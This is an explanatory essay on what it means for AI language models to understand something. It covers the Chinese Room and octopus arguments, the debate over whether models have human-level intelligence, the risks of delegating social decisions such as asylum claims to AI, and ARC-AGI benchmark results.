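# The limits of current AI systems' understanding, and what they mean for delegating social decisions

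## What does it mean to say that an AI system understands something?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists study whether an artificial system can understand something, such as a language, a law of physics or a person, and what would show that it does. Philosophers disputed the matter decades before any machine could hold a conversation. Today the dispute is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and it matters in practice because people now act on what these systems produce. The word "understanding" has no agreed meaning. "There's definitely no consensus," Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025).

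### How developers build a language model and an agent

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one list of numbers into another. To convert text into numbers, a program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token becomes a list of numbers, and successive layers of the network revise that list based on the tokens before it. The list for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, and those of the animal may fade if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

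The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and score its guesses about each next token. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the token that comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole body of text. For Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that the weights hold a lossy compression of the training text, "not a table of canned completions", and that the model uses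 them to compute probabilities for whatever passage it receives, including passages nobody has written before.

A network fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train the same weights further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main methods of this post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on selected examples from the field where developers want it to improve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions paid crowd workers who do this "preference selection". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a check, for instance whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In its documentation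 for GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributes its models' ability to reason to reinforcement learning. In practice, reasoning here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Such checks are easy to find for equations and software but much harder to find for a question such as which parent a child should live with, so training for that kind of question has to rely on what human raters prefer.

The model described so far only takes in text and returns text. Developers can turn it into an agent, a model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, by adding software around it. That software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as to search the web or run a program, carries them out, and feeds the results back as input. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also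 includes in its definition of an agent that it does this "with little to no human oversight".

### A system and a target

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, meaning the particular thing to be understood. On this view, the question "Does AI understand?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a target. "Language" is too broad to be a target, since it could mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system might do well with the syntax and badly with the meanings.

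A claim about understanding also needs to specify the system. It may concern language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to tools, or a model and a person working as a unit. Chen and colleagues match each level with a question about people. Asking whether language models understand language is like asking whether human beings do. Asking about a model with tools is more like asking whether the graduates of some institute understand logic when they have pencil and paper. At the widest level, the matching question is whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

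These distinctions change the answers people get. Lin cites GeneGPT, an early system that connected a language model to the databases of a US biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems), while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone asking whether "the model" understands genomics therefore has to say whether they mean the language model alone or the model connected to the databases. Product names don't reliably identify the underlying model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two products with identical weights and different safeguards, and Chen and colleagues point out that a single product may send queries to several models.

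Once we have fixed the system and the target, we still have to say what relation between them counts as understanding. Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, and that this comes in degrees, but they soon disagree about the rest.

### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues illustrate the main disagreement with two simple programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. One looks the distance up in a table of measurements, and the other computes it from the formula *d* = 0.5*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared.

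For 3 seconds, the formula gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 9 = 44.1 metres. For 2.5 seconds, it gives 30.6 metres, but a table of whole seconds has no entry for that time. A programmer could make the table program average the entries on either side, 19.6 metres at 2 seconds and 44.1 metres at 3. The result is 31.9 metres, which is more than a metre too far because distance grows with the square of the time, not in proportion to it.

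The table can still score higher than the formula on a test. In the paper's example, the table gives the right answer to 83% of the questions and the formula to 76%, because the measurements in the table reflect air resistance and the formula leaves it out. Which program understands falling objects better?

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score must then favour the table program over the formula. Few researchers would judge by the score alone. Chen and colleagues observe that benchmark builders usually want to measure some wider ability and deliberately add unfamiliar cases to see whether performance carries over. Once such cases count, the formula does better. The table program could not answer any question on a test made up entirely of half-seconds. Nor could it answer questions about how things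 would be if circumstances were different, which many philosophers regard as central to understanding. On the Moon, where *g* is about 1.6, an object falls roughly 7 metres in 3 seconds. Changing one number in the formula gives that answer, while the table would need a new set of measurements.

Ability-based accounts are weakest when they infer a general ability from a finite number of tests. If the formula program does well on every question about objects in a vacuum, it might have some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of objects falling in a vacuum. A question about a feather in a breeze would quickly show which. High scores are also weaker evidence once developers optimise a system for the test.

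On model-based accounts, a system understands something if it has the right internal representation of it. The formula program explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while the table does so at best implicitly. On this view, the formula program therefore has the deeper understanding despite scoring seven points lower on the test, because the score is only indirect evidence of understanding. Researchers most often look for a world model, which is a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's behaviour. They have searched for such models in networks trained on board games and taxi routes. Model-based accounts also give a natural meaning to depth of understanding. A representation that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

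It is hard to say which internal properties matter for understanding, and hard to find them, because the methods for examining the inside of a network work only under limited conditions and can mislead. Internal representations may also not be enough. A student's brain might demonstrably encode Newton's law of gravitation while the student keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that this student understands the law, which suggests that understanding requires a representation that affects behaviour.

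Some philosophers accordingly combine the two accounts. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and the target, and reliable prediction. He argues that current systems often meet this standard but in a "fractured" way, without the unity that scientists hope for in a theory. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, come closest to the contrast between table and formula with their term "principled understanding", which applies when a network stops relying on memorised facts and arrives at a compact internal mechanism that connects them. A single language model could hold something like a formula for addition and something like a table for the customs of a small town, which is another reason to name the target when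 saying that a system understands.

### The right history and the right experience

Some people add one or both of two further requirements to either account. They may deny that a system understands something even if it performs well and has a good internal model.

One proposed condition is that the system's abilities or representations came from the right kind of connection with what it is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A different Alex, similar in every relevant respect, would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but the system has never dealt with her. Anyone who says that the therapist understands the first Alex but not the second is relying on history, because nothing else differs. Philosophers disagree about what sort of connection is enough. Some argue that a language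 model has an indirect link to strawberries through the people who wrote about them, while others insist on perception and action. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher quoted by the Harvard Gazette, takes the stricter view that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not."

This requirement doesn't clearly favour either program in the falling-objects example. The table program's entries come directly from real falls, so there is a good case that it has some understanding of those objects in those conditions, though it would be generous to say it understands gravity. The example doesn't specify where the other program's formula came from. If the formula is ultimately based on measurements, as it presumably is, it can support the claim that the program understands gravity. People who assume different origins for the formula will therefore reach different verdicts.

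The other requirement is subjective experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can define the word. Understanding a grieving person may likewise require some sense of what grief is like. This requirement doesn't distinguish the two programs, since neither feels anything about gravity, but it may partly explain the appeal of the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience is better seen as a cause of understanding than as part of it. Perhaps people can only form an adequate representation of love by having loved, in which case their understanding would consist of the representation, and the experience would be how they acquired it. This suggestion is hard to test because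 there is no accepted method for measuring experience.

### Evidence of understanding

Much of the dispute about AI comes from confusing evidence of understanding with understanding itself. Licensing authorities, for example, treat a high score on the bar exam as a sign that a law graduate has the knowledge and abilities that legal practice requires. This is reasonable because people who score well tend to have both. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored within the top 10% on the exam, but it had no experience of legal practice, and its score may not have reflected the ability to handle new cases, which the exam is meant to identify in people. The score settles whether GPT-4 understands law only on a strictly ability-based account that equates legal understanding with passing such exams. Otherwise it is one piece of evidence, and its strength depends on whether an inference that works for people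 also works for a machine.

Harder benchmarks cannot settle whether an AI system understands something, because benchmarks measure only performance. Two researchers may agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it understands anxiety, because one goes by its excellent scores on questions about anxiety and the other by its lack of any experience of it. Chen and colleagues note that a decision to let an AI therapist practise could depend on this sort of disagreement. They suggest choosing an account of understanding to suit the system's purpose. Performance may be all that matters for a tool, while history and experience plausibly count for more in a system that acts as a therapist, teacher or companion. This rule is sensible, but people can still disagree about which purpose a system serves. For example, an AI system that assesses claims for disability benefits is a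 tool to the agency but something rather different to the claimant.

### Human-like understanding, social decisions and delegation

Human-like understanding generalises, fails and connects to experience in roughly the ways a person's does. A system can meet part of this demanding standard, since a model might extend what it has learned to new cases as well as any person and still make mistakes that no person would make. Lin makes a related distinction between functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and embodied, experiential understanding. He credits current models with substantial functional understanding within limited domains but says they lack the embodied, experiential kind. *Beyond World Models* (2025) asks whether a world model, an internal record of states and the transitions between them, amounts to human-like understanding at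 all, and notes how hard it is to reach a single account of what understanding is.

A social decision is one made for or about other people, where the goals are open to dispute and the people affected are owed reasons. Examples include granting asylum, removing a child from a home, and choosing which patients on a waiting list to treat first. Predicting how an object will fall is not a social decision, because everyone agrees on what a correct answer is and measuring time and distance will settle any disagreement.

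Delegation means letting an AI output settle a decision with little independent checking or deliberation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses this definition to distinguish delegation from searching for information. A person who stops taking a drug because a chatbot advised it, without consulting anyone or anything else, has delegated the decision, while a person who only asks the chatbot what the drug does has not. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that nobody yet knows how common delegation is, because most studies record what people intend or report rather than what they do when something is at stake.

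An individual who relies on a chatbot's advice has chosen to ask, can ignore the answer, and usually bears the consequences. Such use affects society mainly when millions of people take advice from the same few models and their choices grow more alike. When an institution lets a system decide cases, the consequences fall on an applicant or a defendant who did not choose the system and may not know that it exists. This is still true if an official signs the decision but has no time to do more than approve it. The two situations can also overlap, since a judge who privately asks a chatbot how to rule and follows the answer has delegated a social decision without any institution having adopted a system.

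Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno contrast this with reliance on human professionals, which is partial, open to challenge and tied to professional responsibility. They warn that reliance on a model may have none of these features. The warning is somewhat too strong for institutions, since an organisation can still answer for the system it uses. In a case Lin cites, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot itself could be responsible.

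A gap between an AI system's performance and human-like understanding might matter for social decisions in several ways. Institutions usually judge people's competence by qualifications and track records, which are informative partly because people who do well on familiar cases tend to cope with unfamiliar ones, and to fail in ways that colleagues recognise. If a system fails differently, its record on ordinary cases is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unusual applicant. When the goals themselves are in dispute, there may also be no agreed correct answer that would expose the error. And a person who loses a benefit or custody of a child is owed the reasons for the decision, but a system might give fluent reasons that played no part in the result. A gap does not by itself imply any of these problems. The table program outscored the formula on the same test, and it is the better program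 for someone who only needs distances at whole seconds, in air.

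## Do philosophical arguments show that language models cannot understand?

Some philosophers and linguists think that language models cannot understand anything, whatever their test scores, because of how the models work or learn. The best-known arguments for this view are John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, and a story about an octopus that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told in 2020. Neither shows that current models cannot understand. Searle's argument depends on a premise that many researchers reject, and the octopus story assumes a kind of training that developers no longer use. In February 2026 four researchers argued in *Nature* that current models already have human-level intelligence, but their argument also depends on a disputed premise.

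### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, a reader will infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

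Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Searle stipulates that these answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs:

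1. A person can carry out any computer program by hand.
2. A person could carry out a program that answers questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that this person lacks.
4. Therefore, running a program is never enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's argument targets functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on the material that fills those roles. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a thinking machine, and he left open whether other materials could also produce thought.

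Searle's argument applies to language models even though nobody writes a rule book for them, because he lets his opponents choose any program. With enough paper and time, a person could do the arithmetic a model uses to pick its next token, and would learn no Chinese by doing it.

According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Someone might insist that he now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that the stomach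 also processes information, on some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

Searle is right that good answers alone don't establish the systems reply. But his response to it assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no process he carries out in his head does either. If asked in English whether he understands Chinese, the man would say no, but if asked in Chinese, he would presumably say yes, since Searle stipulates that he answers as a native speaker would. Searle may be right to trust the English answer, but the thought experiment gives no independent reason to do so, so people who don't share his intuition have no reason to accept his conclusion.

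The robot reply is that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, because its symbols would then have some connection with the world. Searle first points out that this concedes that understanding depends on more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he has no idea that some of the symbols he sends out move an arm. Similarly, someone working through the arithmetic of a model that accepts photographs would receive each photograph as more numbers, without knowing what they represented.

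Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* says Searle's Chinese room argument no longer holds, because language models connect words to meanings and Searle's rule book does not. As an illustration, it plots animals by how deadly and how fast they are, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so animals that are more alike are closer together on the map. In training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, and many models also link it to images.

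This is a good reason to drop the rule book as a picture of how language models work. It matters a lot on a model-based account of understanding, because such a map might be part of the right internal representation. But it doesn't refute Searle, because the man could calculate with lists of numbers and never learn that one of them stands for tigers. The article defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way a brain does when a person has the experience of understanding. Searle had already rejected that idea in 1980, arguing that a network of water pipes copying the firing pattern of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would still understand nothing.

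### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, direct their argument at how language models learn. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning, for them, is a relation *M* made up of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, which is no part of the sentence. Their argument is as follows:

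1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore, such a system cannot learn meaning.

In the story that illustrates this, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies, without ever having seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", and the reply seems adequate only because A supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't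 give her any useful advice.

Searle stipulates that his room passes every test. Bender and Koller instead predict that their octopus will eventually fail one, and they tested this prediction on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When prompted for help with a bear attack, it suggested, among other things, punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. It also completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six and ten in different attempts, and Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Current models add three and five easily and can prove theorems.

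That success doesn't refute their conclusion, because it doesn't describe current models, which developers also train on images, human ratings and automatic checks of the models' answers. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning to the extent that they reflect what speakers intend. They even grant that computer code gives a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding" if it includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input.

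It is also doubtful that text contains only one side of the relation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) points out that patterns among words have causes in the world. Hikers see mountains and trails together, and afterwards they write "mountain" near "trail". A model trained on their writing is therefore indirectly connected to mountains through the people who saw them. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that word patterns with the right causes may be enough to give a model's words meaning, though they don't claim to have worked this out in detail.

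In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing to link the two. They call it "patently unfair" to ask this system how many dogs in a picture are jumping, since its training data never connect the word "dog" with any dog. Ramidi and Scharp describe an attempt at something similar but simpler by Schnaus and colleagues, who took one model trained on images and one trained on text, and looked for the pairing of words with images that made the similarities in one model match those in the other. For example, if the text model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck", the image model should show the same pattern for pictures of them. With ten categories, the method matched all of them correctly in the best case. A classifier built this way, without any labelled pairs, sorted photographs from a standard collection with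 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Matching ten words to ten kinds of picture is much easier than following instructions for building a catapult, and the classifier was wrong almost half the time. The researchers also helped the method by choosing words and pictures that covered the same ten things. Still, even partial success counts against Bender and Koller's claim that learning meaning from form is impossible in principle. They argued that their octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of objects.

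The link through human writers carries only what people write down. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports about the *Nature* article, one commenter reports that law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter's explanation is that models learn from written judgments, which leave out some of the considerations that judges act on. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, the problem would be hard to fix by training models on more judgments.

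Other critics attack the first premise. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) says the proof is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. For example, some researchers think a word's meaning depends partly on its role among other words, and text contains a great deal of information about that role. Bender and Koller reply that similarity between words is only a weak reflection of meaning. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that the octopus lacks crucial information and would give itself away, but denies that this shows anything about such models in general.

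Bender and Koller consider systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, the surprising consequence might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who responds this way to every success can keep the conclusion that language models cannot understand, but can no longer use it to predict what a model will get wrong.

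### Parrots and the two camps

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this sceptical view its slogan, "stochastic parrots". They meant that a language model strings words together according to how probable the combinations are, without any reference to meaning. People now also use the phrase for a broader claim, that models only recombine what they have read and so must fail on truly new problems. This claim is easier to test, and it can be false even if the original one is true.

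By the time ChatGPT appeared, researchers who work on language processing were almost evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 respondents said yes and 49% said no.

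Those who said that models understood, or soon would, pointed mainly to performance, including scores on tests with names such as "reading comprehension". Mitchell and Krakauer show how such scores can mislead. In one test, a model had to decide which of two statements fitted an argument, for instance whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" went with a case for letting felons vote. BERT, a language model from Google, came close to human performance. Other researchers then found that the test allowed a shortcut, because words such as "not" helped to give away the answer. When they removed this pattern, BERT did no better than chance. The opposing camp held that models learn the form of language without its meaning because they have no experience of the world, so that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

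Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that both sides may be working with too narrow an idea of understanding. People rely on a few examples and compact ideas of cause and effect, while language models rely on correlations in more text than anyone could read. If those correlations support good predictions, it may be better to call this another kind of understanding than a shortcut. In their view, statistical models would do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where knowledge is scarce but causes are clear. This was a forecast about the models of 2023, and only tests of current ones can show how much of it still holds. We would also still need to work out which kind of understanding a judge or a social worker needs.

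### The case for human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, answered yes. The article's subject is general intelligence, which the authors take to be competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. It bears on understanding because of how they propose to detect it. When we assess other people, they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We go by what people say and do. Their argument can be put like this:

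1. People credit one another with general intelligence on the evidence of behaviour.
2. The same behaviour should count as equally good evidence in a machine.
3. Current language models behave in ways that would be more than enough evidence in a person.
4. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

Johnson, in an account for the authors' university, UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges who exchanged text messages with GPT-4.5 and with people took the model for the human 73% of the time. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement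 because few people reach it.

Some of their answers to objections are convincing. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and we don't call them unintelligent. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. In reply to the objection that models don't set their own goals, they argue that an Oracle of Delphi that spoke only when asked, but answered accurately, would still be intelligent.

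They are less convincing on bodies and on world models. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. That shows that a person can exercise intelligence with very little movement, but Hawking had learned about the world with a body. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, also finds their argument inconsistent, because they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then treat it as bias when critics count tasks that involve movement. They also say that a system has a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances. This defines a world model as an ability rather than an internal representation, and anyone who holds a model-based account will reject it.

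### Two black boxes

Most published replies dispute that behaviour is as good evidence of understanding in a machine as it is in a person. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin describes a look-up table so large that it contains a suitable response to anything a person could type. It would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also argues that how a thing came about is proper evidence of what it is. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit.

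Maudlin's lookup table shows that intelligence must be more than giving the right output. It is a weaker argument against treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Such a table could not exist, because it would have to be larger than the visible universe, so a real system that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up answers. Maudlin is right that we then have to ask what it is doing.

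Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and Belkin's group treats people and models as equal black boxes and judges both by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. People designed language models, and we already know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to bring in understanding. Searle similarly held that it would be rational to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but only until we found out that a formal program was behind its behaviour.

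The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If we know that a model predicts tokens, we know what developers trained it to do, but not how it does it. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* article, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful". The idea that a known mechanism rules out understanding also has a problem. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people had never understood anything.

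In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating. Comparing only the ratings on clear cases would not have revealed this difference. The experiment dates from 2025, and they cite no repetition with newer models. Some of their other claims, such as that models struggle with long tasks, have quickly become outdated.

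Several critics think the problem begins with the concept of intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, insists that what intelligence is and how we could tell whether something has it are separate questions. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the view that Searle attacked. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

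### From a notion of understanding to a prediction

These arguments can help us find out which notion of understanding a person holds. Someone who agrees with Searle about the man who has memorised the rules believes that understanding requires more than the right program and the right answers. Someone who accepts the systems reply probably believes that a system's abilities or internal organisation are enough. Further facts about GPT-2 or its successors will not settle that disagreement.

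Settling whether language models understand will not show how a model will handle its next case. If an immigration office is considering letting a model assess asylum claims, Searle's Chinese room argument gives it no reason to expect that the model will misjudge unusual applicants, because the room he imagines answers every question as well as a native speaker. His argument could at most support a different objection, that applicants deserve a decision from someone who understands them, however accurate the model is. Citing the *Nature* article in the model's favour would be a similar mistake, because most people have general intelligence, and most of them would be bad at assessing asylum claims without training.

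Melanie Mitchell's notion of understanding does bear on the official's worry. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* quotes her as saying that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". To find out whether a model understands asylum claims in this sense, the office would have to test it on claims unlike those it has seen.

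## How do current systems do on unfamiliar problems and in real work?

The best AI systems of late 2026 can solve unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as people if they can keep a record of their earlier thinking. They have also found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. But in ordinary office work, they still make mistakes serious enough that an employer would send the work back.

### Games without instructions

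In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill rather than how well it performs skills it has practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles, mostly by having a computer try large numbers of possible programs (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, takes people about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The winning score in that year's competition was 24%. A year later, the winning score was 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

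Practice may explain some of this progress. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on very many similar puzzles. If so, high scores are weaker evidence of how a model copes with something new.

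ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 private.

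To make sure people could solve the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

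The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If the typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. When people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

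In March, the best model tested on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that completed the easy first level of every game as efficiently as people, but completed no other levels, would have scored roughly ten times as much. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score, 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

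### Why the set-up mattered

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The longer reasoning it produces before each reply is lost by the next move, so it has to work much of it out again, as a person would if they lost their whole train of thought after every move. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses the earlier conversation when it grows too long. According to Faisal, the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December show similar gaps for newer models.

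| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Developers can choose how much reasoning Astra does, and in the standard set-up its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so part of the gain probably comes from a fuller record of the game itself. On games that Astra solved in both set-ups, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

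OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng, Wang and colleagues changed more than the memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They report a score of about 99%, but on the easier public games, and they gave models a second try at games where the first score was low.

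Better software doesn't always help. A system from Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 use code to search its record of past moves. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra also did much better than its predecessor in the standard set-up, and lost memory can't explain the difference because both had to rely on notes. Astra must have been better at working out the games, at taking notes, or at both.

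ARC Prize still reports both scores. It argues that the standard set-up allows fair comparisons between companies and that a system with general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and models differ in how well they do it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. But the adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

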